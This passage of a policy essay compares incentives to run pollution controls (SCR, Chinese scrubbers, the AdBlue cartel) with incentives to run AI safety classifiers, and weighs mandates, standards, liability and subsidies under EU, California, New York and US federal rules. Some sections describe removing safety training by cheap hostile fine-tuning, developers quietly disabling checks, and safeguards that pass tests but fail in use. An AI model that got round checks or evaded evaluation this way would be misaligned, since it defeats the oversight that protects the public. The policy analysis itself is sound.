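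The pattern also put the cleanest equipment where it was needed less. Deregulated states tended to have worse air, and a larger share of the permitted pollution ended up there. Fowlie cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of daily emissions from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death.

### Nitrogen-oxide controls that plants stopped using

Plants that bought SCR did not always use it. McNevin (2015), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, examined official emissions data from eastern states for the 16 ozone seasons (May to September) between 1999 and 2014. The number of coal units with SCR in those states grew from 6 in 1998 to 250 in 2014. Their average NOx emission rate was lowest around 2005 and 2006, then rose, fastest after 2010.

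McNevin's main explanation is that permits became cheaper than ammonia. He assumes that removing a ton of nitrogen oxides takes about a ton of ammonia. *EGU NOx Mitigation Strategies TSD* (2015), a technical document from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives a figure of 0.57 tons, because ammonia molecules are lighter than nitrogen oxide molecules. The last column of the table uses the agency's figure.

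| Trading programme | Permit to emit one ton | One ton of ammonia | Ammonia needed to remove one ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | $600–1,700, after an early spike | $100–200 | $57–114 |
| 2003–2008 | About $2,000 on average | $340 | $194 |
| 2009–2014 | $6,650 at first, under $100 from August 2011 | $470 | $268 |

The lower ratio weakens McNevin's argument a little, since permit prices had to fall further before ammonia cost more than permits. But they did fall far enough, because companies had carried over about 275,000 unused permits from the previous programme and the EPA issued almost 200,000 extra ones, leaving more permits than plants needed.

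According to EPA's *EGU NOx Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2017), a plant can save money by using less ammonia or by leaving a worn catalyst in place. Either way, the equipment keeps running but removes less pollution.

By 2014, the units with SCR among the region's 200 largest emitters had emission rates averaging 3.3 times their own best. One unit emitted 0.355 pounds per million BTU of fuel energy before it got SCR and 0.039 pounds in 2005, its best year. In 2014 it emitted 0.367 pounds, slightly more than before it had SCR. McNevin estimates that running SCR less caused more than 290,000 tons of avoidable emissions over the 2010 to 2014 seasons.

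Coal plants also faced other pressures. The price of natural gas fell by 77% between 2008 and 2012, which helped gas plants take business from coal plants, and demand for electricity declined. McNevin does not separate these effects statistically, but he does compare states. SCR units kept their emissions low in western states outside the programme and in some eastern states where operating permits effectively required plants to run them. In Pennsylvania and New York, every operating SCR unit cut back. Gas was cheap across the country, so it cannot easily explain why plants with binding limits kept their controls on.

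The estimate of 290,000 tons is less certain than the pattern, because equipment ages and some units might have been unable to match their best year even with plenty of ammonia. McNevin worked for New Jersey's environment department, and an association of northeastern air agencies helped fund the paper. Northeastern states receive pollution from plants upwind, which gives them an interest in the result.

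The plants that cut back on pollution controls could legally cover the extra emissions with permits. The region's total emissions still fell as gas replaced coal.

### Separate incentives to install and to run

A plant's owner makes two decisions about SCR. Before buying it, the owner compares many years of savings with the price of the equipment. Afterwards, the owner cannot get that money back, so only the running cost matters. If p is the price of emitting a ton, c is the cost of removing one, and q is the number of tons removed each year, the two decisions are:

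install if (p − c) × q > l × K

run if p > c

In Fowlie's data, SCR removed an average of 12 tons a day, or 1,836 tons over a 153-day season. If permits cost $2,000 a ton and ammonia costs $194 for each ton removed, SCR saves the owner $3.3 million a season, enough to justify the $2.4 million yearly payment in the earlier example. If permits then fall to $100 and ammonia costs $268, running the equipment costs $308,000 a season more than buying permits. The owner therefore switches it off, even though buying it made sense when permits were expensive.

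Raising p enough can therefore persuade owners to install a control, but it does not keep the control running if p later falls. A subsidy for the equipment does not keep it running either, because it reduces K without changing the owner's second decision, which is whether to run the equipment.

McNevin recommends performance standards alongside trading, so that plants still have a reason to run their controls when permits are cheap. Regulators later moved in this direction. According to an expert declaration from Synapse Energy (2023), a consultancy, the EPA's 2023 rule set a daily backstop emission rate for coal units with SCR, to begin in 2024. EPA (2023) also estimated the cost of restarting and fully running existing SCR separately from the cost of new equipment.

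### Paying Chinese plants to run their scrubbers

China had a similar problem with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust. *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009) used records of 712 projects to track their installation. The share of coal capacity with scrubbers rose from 10% at the end of 2005 to 48% at the end of 2007. Before a plant could register a scrubber, it had to run the equipment continuously for 168 hours. This made it hard to register a scrubber that did not exist, but a week of operation is little evidence that a plant kept its scrubber running in the years that followed.

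In April 2007, after inspections, China's environment agency announced that fewer than 40% of scrubbers were ready and running reliably and continuously. Plants paid a charge for the sulphur dioxide they emitted, but it was too low to make much difference. Even after a planned increase to $166 per ton by 2010, a plant burning typical coal would pay only $1.30 per megawatt-hour if it never ran its scrubber. Xu and colleagues had no Chinese figures for the cost of running a scrubber, but the US average was $1.20 per megawatt-hour.

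A new policy that began on 1 July 2007 required plants with scrubbers to install continuous monitors and send the data to the government in real time. A plant that ran its scrubber all the time could sell electricity for an extra $2.00 per megawatt-hour. This premium fell to zero if the scrubber ran 80% of the time. Below that, the plant paid a penalty, which reached $9.90 if the scrubber never ran.

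The table compares the two extremes, using the planned 2010 charge, the US running cost and a scrubber that removes 85% of the sulphur dioxide.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Scrubber always on | Scrubber always off |
|---|---|---|
| Running the scrubber | $1.20 | $0 |
| Emission charge | $0.20 | $1.30 |
| Total without the 2007 policy | $1.40 | $1.30 |
| Premium or penalty | −$2.00 | $9.90 |
| Total with the policy | −$0.60 | $11.20 |

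Without the policy, a plant would save 10 cents by leaving its scrubber off, but with the policy it would lose $11.80 by doing so. In 2005 the emission charge was only half as high, so plants had a stronger incentive to switch off their scrubbers than the table suggests.

The 28 gigawatts of scrubbers in Jiangsu, a coastal province, ran 62% of the time in May 2007 and 97% in July, the policy's first month. The increase is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues give no comparison group, and the result covers only one month in one province. The payments and the monitors were also introduced together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The two probably depended on each other, since payments based on unverified reports would have rewarded plants for lying.

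### The carmakers' agreement on AdBlue

Diesel cars have a smaller version of the same equipment. The car injects AdBlue, a fluid containing urea, into its exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The manufacturer decides how large the tank is and how much fluid the car uses, but the driver has to keep refilling the tank. Much of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people.

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for breaking competition law, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021). Daimler also took part but paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

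According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, the companies agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last for 10,000 kilometres. They thought this meant 8–10 litres for most manufacturers, based on average use of 0.8–1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres. Smaller tanks saved weight and space. The companies continued to coordinate tank sizes and refill ranges until 1 October 2014, and exchanged information about how much fluid their cars would use.

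The companies knew that using more AdBlue could remove more nitrogen oxides than the law required in some real driving conditions, but it would also have required larger tanks or more frequent refills. For example, a car that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres would empty a 10-litre tank after about 6,700 kilometres. The companies signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the legal standards.

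The Commission did not find that the agreement had made cars dirtier. The companies never introduced a uniform tank size, and their tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. The Commission treated the agreement as illegal because of its purpose, so it did not need to prove an effect on emissions. It reduced the fines by 20% because it had not previously punished a cartel on these grounds alone.

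The decision also did not cover cheating in emissions tests. The European Commission's competition department said in a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), that it saw no reason to pursue the companies' joint development of software for AdBlue dosing. Each manufacturer set the doses for its own cars, and the department saw no sign that the shared software made the equipment less effective. BMW's press office gives a more favourable account in Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, which says the talks had no influence on BMW's products and were meant to help create a convenient network for refilling AdBlue.

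The case is therefore weaker evidence than McNevin's about what happens to pollution when a control is expensive to run. It does show that manufacturers worried about recurring inconvenience as well as money, and preferred not to compete by cleaning more than the law required.

### The cost of requiring scrubbers

A regulator could try to avoid these problems by requiring specific equipment. From 1978, US rules effectively required new coal plants to install scrubbers, partly to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal. Many plants could have cut their emissions more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal, with more of the cost in operation and less in capital.

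A 1990 law introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide and let plants choose how to cut emissions. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) used data from 1985 to 1994 to estimate how much it cost 734 generating units to cut emissions by changing fuel. It then projected the yearly cost of meeting the national limit in 2010 under three policies.

| Policy | Yearly cost in 2010 (1995 dollars) |
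|---|---|
| Required scrubbers | $2.6 billion |
| The same maximum emission rate for every unit | $1.82 billion |
| Permit trading that works perfectly | $1.04 billion |

Half of the saving between the first policy and the third comes from letting plants choose how to meet a standard. The other half comes from trading, because plants that can cut emissions cheaply make larger cuts and sell permits to the rest.

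The projection assumes that technology would keep improving as it had before 1995. If improvement had stopped then, trading would still have cost much less than the uniform standard, at $1.51 billion compared with $2.23 billion. A bigger problem is that real markets did not work perfectly. In 1995, plants spent $832 million on reductions that could have cost as little as $552 million. That was more than the $802 million the uniform standard would have cost. The gap between actual and lowest possible cost grew the following year.

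The same cost-recovery rules that Fowlie studied may be part of the reason. Some state commissions approved spending on scrubbers in advance but left utilities unsure whether they could recover the cost of other methods. The federal law also gave extra permits to plants that installed scrubbers. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) likewise says that trading saved less than expected partly because some plants chose scrubbers over cheaper low-sulphur coal.

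Costs also fell for reasons outside the programme. Carlson and colleagues estimate that between 1985 and 1995 the cost of removing one more ton fell by about $250 at a typical unit. Lower fuel prices, helped by cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal, explain about 80% of the fall. A plant that had to use a scrubber could not take full advantage of these lower prices.

### What inventors improved under each rule

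Patents for sulphur dioxide controls peaked before emissions trading began, although economists often expect trading to produce more innovation than a technology mandate does. To explain this, Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, examined what the inventions did, using patent records and data on 180 scrubbers that plants installed between 1973 and 1997.

Under the mandate, most new plants had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Of the 41 scrubbers covered by that rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Plants had no reason to pay for better cleaning, but they still wanted to spend less on running the equipment. Popp found that the average patent from before 1990 was saving a plant $4,077 a year in running costs four years later (in 1982 dollars). With about 71 patents a year, one year's inventions would save a plant roughly $290,000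 a year, almost a tenth of a typical scrubber's $3.05 million running cost.

A year's patents under the mandate raised the share of pollution that scrubbers removed by only 0.02 percentage points. After 1990, a plant that cleaned its exhaust more thoroughly could sell its spare permits, and a year's patents from this trading period raised removal by about 1.6 points. They also cut running costs by $6,445 per patent.

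The sample has only 26 scrubbers from the trading period, and the plants that bought them differed from earlier buyers. Before 1990, many plants had to buy scrubbers. Later, plants could choose low-sulphur coal instead, so those that still bought scrubbers may have been the ones with the most to gain from high performance. Popp controls for fuel prices and other regulations, but this change in buyers could still explain some of the difference.

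Strict rules can still create a market for a control that nobody would otherwise buy. A review co-written by David Hounshell of Carnegie Mellon University found that innovation in nitrogen-oxide controls in Japan, Germany and the United States began only after governments introduced strict limits. The capital and running costs of one such control, selective catalytic reduction (SCR), later fell. Popp's results suggest that the wording of a rule affects whether inventors make the equipment cheaper, more effective or both.

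### How AI checks differ from pollution controls

Modified burners resemble a training fix, and SCR a runtime check. The burners use no ammonia, so a plant that stopped running SCR still kept the smaller reduction from its burners. Similarly, a developer that switches off a classifier to save computing power still has whatever protection it trained into the model.

But software is much cheaper to copy than a scrubber. Each power plant needs its own equipment, while a developer can train a text classifier once and run copies on thousands of servers. Probes have to be trained separately for each model, but they can then be copied too. The high fixed costs that discouraged deregulated plants and kept newcomers out of the cement industry should matter less for AI checks, although training and testing a classifier can still take weeks of staff time.

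Running costs have also risen for pollution controls and fallen for classifiers. The price of ammonia more than doubled over the three trading programmes, while the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell to about 1%. Under the rule for running a control, a lower running cost c means that a smaller p is enough to make running it worthwhile, so a developer now has less to gain from switching its classifiers off. Deployers have benefited less, because the filters they buy have not become cheaper as fast as the models have.

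Computing power is only part of what a developer saves by weakening or turning off a check. An AI company's customers notice when a classifier blocks their work, whereas a power company's customers cannot tell whether its scrubber is on. If false positives drive customers away, c should include the lost sales. A developer could then have a strong reason to weaken even a check that costs almost nothing to run.

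Harm from AI models is also much harder to price than pollution. A smokestack monitor measures pollution hour by hour, and each additional ton can require the owner to use another permit. No instrument measures how much an AI model has contributed to cyberattacks or weapons. Serious cases are rare, may come to light years later and may involve several models. If a developer turned off its biology classifier for a month and nothing happened, that would be very little evidence about the danger.

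China's policy suggests a partial substitute, because it based payments on the share of time that scrubbers ran. A developer could likewise record the share of requests that its classifier screened. But a high share would not prove that the check worked well. Plants could run SCR with too little ammonia or a worn catalyst, and a developer could screen every request with a classifier that blocks only the most obvious attacks or has not been updated for new jailbreaks.

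Testers can look for such weaknesses by sending their own attacks, but equipment may perform differently in a test than in ordinary use. In an English case against carmakers, claimants alleged about 40 ways that diesel cars controlled pollution better in official tests than on the road, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026). Some allegations concerned how carmakers had programmed AdBlue doses. Only about seven of the alleged devices were said to recognise the test itself. An AI check could also do well in a test without any deception, because the testers used familiar attacks.

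Another difference is that people who want dangerous help can look for a company that has switched off its check. When 97% of Jiangsu's scrubber capacity was running, sulphur dioxide did not move to the other 3%. Suppose there are ten equally capable AI services, and nine run a check that stops 95% of attacks. The checks stop 85.5% of all attacks if attackers choose a service at random, but none if they all find the tenth service.

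Permit trading works best when a ton of pollution does the same harm wherever it comes from. Fowlie's results show that this was only roughly true of nitrogen oxides. It is much less true of AI misuse, because one company's unusually strong check cannot make up for a rival's missing one if attackers can easily switch to the rival's model.

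## Whether regulation should favour training or deployment

If permit trading does not suit AI misuse, a regulator has at least five other ways to make models safer. It could require a particular training fix or a particular runtime check. Economists call such rules technology mandates because they prescribe the measure to use. The regulator could instead set a performance standard, which specifies the result and lets the company decide how to reach it. It could also make companies pay for harm through liability or fines, or it could fund some of the safety work through subsidies or free public tools.

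Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have avoided both kinds of mandate. Whether they were right depends partly on how uncertain the costs are, whether a company could pay for the damage from a disaster, and who is best placed to prevent one.

### A charge for harm or a fixed level of safety

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked whether a regulator should charge companies for a harmful activity or limit how much of it they may do. A regulator that knew every company's costs could get the same result either way, but the choice matters when it has to guess those costs.

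Suppose a regulator expects the best level of safety to be 20 units, where one more unit would cost $50 and be worth $50. Each further unit costs companies $1 more than the last. The true cost of every unit is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower than expected. A rule that requires 20 units gets 20 units in both cases. A charge of $50 for each missing unit gets 10 units if costs are high and 30 if they are low, because companies add safety until another unit would cost more than the charge.

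The average advantage of the charge over the rule is:

advantage = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here, σ² is the variance of the cost (10², or 100), c is the rise in cost from one unit to the next, and b is the fall in value from one unit to the next. If the value falls by $3 with each unit, the charge's advantage is 100 × (1 − 3) / 2, or −$100, so the rule is better. If the value falls by only 50 cents, the charge is better by $25.

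When slightly too little protection leads to disaster and more than enough adds little, the value of extra safety falls steeply near a threshold. Protection against biological weapons may be like this, which would favour a fixed level of protection, although nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. For a customer service chatbot, the value of extra safety stays closer to constant, because each mistake does about the same damage.

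The wrong choice of regulation does more harm when costs are uncertain. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in less than a year, which few regulators would have predicted. A required safety level based on the old cost would have left a lot of cheap extra protection unused until the requirement was revised, whereas a charge would have encouraged companies to add that protection immediately.

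Harm from AI misuse is too hard to measure for a regulator to charge for it directly. In practice, a company is more likely to pay for harm after it happens, through the courts.

### When liability is enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has happened. Rules have the advantage when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

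AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. But the worst kinds of misuse could cost more than a developer owns, and victims might never learn which model the attacker used. If H is the harm, A is what the company can pay, and s is the chance that victims win in court, the company expects to pay:

expected payment = s × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose an attack causes $50 billion of harm, the developer has $5 billion, and victims have a 20% chance of proving that its model contributed. The developer's expected payment is $1 billion, or 2% of the harm. A check that lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points is worth $50 million a year to society but saves the developer only $1 million. If the check adds 1% to the cost of running the model in the earlier example, which is $4 million a day, it costs $14.6 million a year. The check is worth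 its cost to society, but liability alone would not give the developer enough financial reason to run it.

Liability works much better for ordinary mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot wrongly denies a customer a $500 refund, the customer knows who did it and has a record of the conversation, and the agency can easily pay.

Relying on lawsuits also means acting only after harm has occurred. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, although early measures might prove unnecessary.

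A government can combine safety rules with liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that a safety rule can set a minimum standard while liability encourages companies with unusually high risks to do more. The best minimum is then lower than it would be without liability.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Both rules and liability have to fall on someone. Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

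The developer of a closed model can often run safety checks at the lowest cost, because it can use a cheap probe while a deployer would have to pay for a separate classifier. Suppose 1,000 deployers would each spend $20,000 a year on a filter against weapons requests, and the developer could protect all of them for $2 million a year. Placing the duty on the developer would save $18 million a year. The deployers might still pay part of the $2 million through higher prices, so who has the duty matters mainly because it affects the total cost.

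Some risks depend on how a deployer uses the model. A bank, for example, knows better than the developer whether its chatbot should discuss investments. But if regulation places a duty only on deployers, and that duty is weak, the developer may do less about safety.

The principle is harder to apply to open-weight models. Companies that host these models for paying customers can run checks. Anyone who runs a private copy could also add a classifier at little cost, but someone who wants to build a weapon would not want to and would ignore a legal duty to do so. For private copies, the last party a regulator can realistically influence is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

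### The five instruments compared

The table applies these ideas to the five instruments.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | What keeps it working after approval | How a regulator could verify it | Effect on small entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mandate | Developer | Mostly the developer, or buyers if it keeps rivals out | Stays in the weights unless someone fine-tunes it away | Test the weights and inspect training records | High fixed cost |
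| Runtime mandate | Whoever runs the model | Sellers and buyers, through prices | Regular inspection and penalties | Logs and secret test requests | Small if cheap checks are available, large for deployers of cheap models |
| Performance standard | Whoever has to meet it | Depends on the method the company chooses | Repeated tests with new attacks | Independent attacks on the finished service | Free choice of method, but a fixed testing bill |
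| Liability or fines | The company or its insurer | Sellers and buyers, plus victims if the company cannot pay | Fear of having to pay | Investigation, usually after harm | Insurance may be expensive, and bankruptcy limits what a small firm can lose |
| Subsidy or public tools | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Payments that depend on use | Same as for the measure itself | Lowers the cost of entry |

A runtime mandate has one clear benefit for the companies it covers, because it removes the penalty for adopting an expensive check before rivals do. But the regulator would have to find out whether companies were still running the check. It could secretly send requests that the check ought to block. If a company skips the check on a random 1% of its traffic, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that goes unchecked:

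1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

These tests would not reveal that the company had switched off a check for one large customer. The model might also refuse the test requests because of its training, which would hide that the classifier was off. Testers would therefore need attacks that get past the model's training, or access to a version without that training.

A performance standard needs more testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a success. The result applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, so someone has to keep inventing new ones. This testing costs about as much for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.

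Fines work only if they are large enough. If breaking a rule saves a company S dollars and the regulator has a chance d of noticing, the fine has to exceed:

minimum fine = S / d

A developer that cared only about money would switch off a check to save $14.6 million if it had a one in four chance of being caught and the fine was less than $58.4 million.

Public tools spread the fixed cost most widely. If 50 small companies would each spend $1 million a year developing and updating a classifier, a government could supply one for $5 million and save $45 million. But all 50 would then have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who got past the public classifier once could use the same method against every company. And if a government paid companies to buy a tool but not to use it, they could leave it idle, as happened with pollution controls.

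### The case for requiring training fixes

The main argument for requiring training fixes is that they are part of the model's weights. A developer can test a model once, and every exact copy will have the same protection, including copies of open-weight models run by cheap hosts. Operators can't save money by skipping this protection, as they could with a separate check on each query, and removing it takes more work than deleting a classifier.

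But that work is easy for many training fixes, as the altered copy of Kimi K3 showed. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after the main training.

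Computing power was not the main obstacle in that test. By the rule that training takes six calculations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A chip that did 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish in less than nine hours and cost about $26 at a rental price of $3 an hour. An attacker would find it harder to collect the right text and judge whether the model had learned from it correctly than to get the computing power. Filtering therefore offers more protection against an amateur than against a well-funded group of specialists.

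Filtering training data is also slow to correct, so regulators could not easily add topics later to the list of material to remove. They would have to anticipate future dangers when first writing the list, without removing knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

Supporters could reply that this is a reason to regulate results. A regulator could require an open-weight model to stay below a set level of dangerous ability after a specified amount of fine-tuning. Developers could meet the standard by filtering, using a better method, or publishing a less capable model.

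### The case for requiring runtime checks

Runtime checks suit threats that change, as Anthropic showed when it replaced one of Fable's classifiers. They also let a developer treat customers differently based on information that fixed weights don't contain, such as whether an account was banned last week.

One objection to regulating deployment is that a company can switch off or weaken a runtime check. Inspections and fines can reduce that risk if inspectors test how well the check works as well as whether it is on.

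One objection to regulating deployment has no good answer: runtime checks do not help when someone runs a private copy of a model and does not want them. The value of requiring checks on closed models therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, even a perfect classifier on the closed one mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

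A mandate could also lock developers into an expensive design. Suppose that in early 2025 a regulator had required every developer to run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, as Anthropic then did. When a probe later offered similar protection at a fraction of the cost, developers would have needed the regulator's permission to use it. Under a performance standard, they could have switched as soon as they passed the tests.

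This is a strong argument against prescribing either measure in detail. It is weaker against a broad rule that developers must screen traffic by some effective method, because they could use a probe to comply.

### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives them a way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

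Companies that sign the code agree to use safety measures that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users. It doesn't prescribe any of them, and it encourages cheaper methods that achieve equal or better safety.

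That makes the code similar to a performance standard, except that each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk. The developer has to justify these criteria to the EU's AI Office and may release the model only if the risk meets them. A developer with lenient criteria could comply more cheaply than a cautious one unless the AI Office objected.

The code also requires developers to allow a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, and to keep monitoring the model after release. Unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the model and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could send the same attacks to both to distinguish what a runtime check stops from what the model's training stops.

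The developer pays for that access, and the safety measures don't stop it from passing the cost on to customers. Smaller companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring.

### What the California and New York laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. The law does not mention classifiers or safety training, so the developer chooses whether to address a risk in training or at deployment.

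SB 53 can turn a voluntary runtime check into a legal obligation. If a developer promises in its framework to screen all traffic for biological weapons, it breaks the law by switching off the classifier that does the screening. But the developer can write a framework too general to commit it to any particular check. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

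California's fines, at most $1 million per violation, may be too small to matter by themselves. On the model that costs $4 million a day to run, switching off a check with a 1% overhead saves $40,000 a day, which adds up to the maximum fine for one violation in 25 days. With a 24% overhead, it takes just over a day. A court might count several violations, and a developer would also have to consider the publicity. The formula for a minimum fine suggests that California relies heavily on reputation.

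An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and prohibited the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53 but now closely resembles it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced most of the original text, requires large developers to describe their safeguards "in detail" but lets them choose which to use. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

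New York, unlike California, also makes large developers pay proportional shares of the regulator's costs. This is the clearest rule about payment in either state law, but it covers supervision rather than the safeguards. The charge does not rise with each query, so it gives developers little reason to raise prices.

Both states use thresholds to protect small entrants. The full requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies that exceed only the computing threshold publish a shorter report. A deployer that buys access to someone else's model has no duties under these parts of either law.

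Congress could override both laws. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the two states as likely targets of a federal effort to displace state AI rules.

### The US framework for access before release

The federal government instead concentrates on testing models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government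 up to 30 days of access before releasing it to trusted partners.

The order explicitly avoids creating a licence requirement. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy publication, argue that the president could not have created one without an existing or new law to support it. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos that June makes this plausible, because a developer that has seen the government use export controls against a competitor may be reluctant to refuse a request for access.

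The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. They therefore could not tell whether it favoured training fixes or runtime checks, or who had to pay for the tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and that developers have little scope to challenge a classified decision.

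Keeping a test's attacks secret can be useful, because a developer that knows them could train its model to pass without making it much safer. There is less reason to keep the rules secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes results without verifiable evidence.

The table shows the status of the four sets of rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the date EU enforcement starts, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date for New York. The EU fine is the maximum under Article 101 of the AI Act.

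| Rules | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models released before August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
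| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Final since August 2026, still unpublished in mid-October |

### Official estimates of compliance costs

Governments have published very little about what these rules cost developers. The official analysis of SB 53 gives no figure for companies. It estimates that California's Department of Justice would spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, mainly on eight staff. That estimate includes the cost of reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to a different state agency.

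The same analysis puts the cost of planning CalCompute at $2.5 million. CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and it is the closest thing in SB 53 to a subsidy for safety work. Buying chips and building the cluster would need separate funding.

If New York's regulator also cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000, enough to run the $4 million-a-day model for less than two and a half hours. Supporters of SB 53 told California's legislature that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. That is probably true of the paperwork, but it does not show what a new safeguard would cost a company that did not already have one.

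When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a product worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models later, so these figures are almost no help in estimating the cost of classifiers or safety training for a frontier model.

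Delay could cost a developer more than paperwork does. If government testing held back a model that earns $10 million a day and costs $4 million a day to run, a 30-day delay would lose the developer $180 million in profit. That is about 12 times the yearly cost of a runtime check that adds 1% to running costs. The real loss should be smaller, because the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own tests, and some customers would buy access later.

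### Which facts would change the choice

The biggest difference is between open and closed weights. Suppose a training fix stops 60% of attacks wherever the model runs, and a runtime check stops 95% of the attacks it screens. If the check screens a share u of all attacks, it stops more of them than the training fix when:

0.95 × u > 0.60, or u > 63%

Runtime checks can cover close to 100% of attackers' use of a closed model. For an open-weight model, that share could be near zero even if 99% of ordinary users went through a host with a good classifier, because attackers can run their own copy. A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model mainly by what it can do without any checks and after fine-tuning. In practice, that favours measures taken in training.

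For a closed model, the regulator can require both a training fix and a runtime check. If the two failed independently, together they would let through 0.40 × 0.05, or 2% of attacks. The combined protection would be somewhat weaker in practice, because a cleverly disguised request may fool both. Even so, a company whose check adds 1% to its computing costs has little reason to drop it after improving its training.

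Query volume matters more when the overhead is high. Suppose a query costs one cent to serve and a training fix costs $1 million. The fix becomes cheaper than a check with a 24% overhead after about 417 million queries, and cheaper than one with a 1% overhead after 10 billion. A training mandate would therefore be hardest to justify for small services that could buy an equally good check cheaply, and a runtime mandate for services with very high traffic and no access to efficient checks. Deployers of very cheap models can be in the latter position because a separate filter may cost more than the model, which is another reason to place the duty on whoever runs the model.

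The severity of the harm affects when a government should act. For mistakes that a company can afford to correct, such as wrong refunds, liability lets each company choose the cheapest combination of training and checks. For help with weapons, a government has good reason to demand proof of safety before release. The proof should be stricter for open weights because the developer cannot withdraw them. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can add a classifier the same week.

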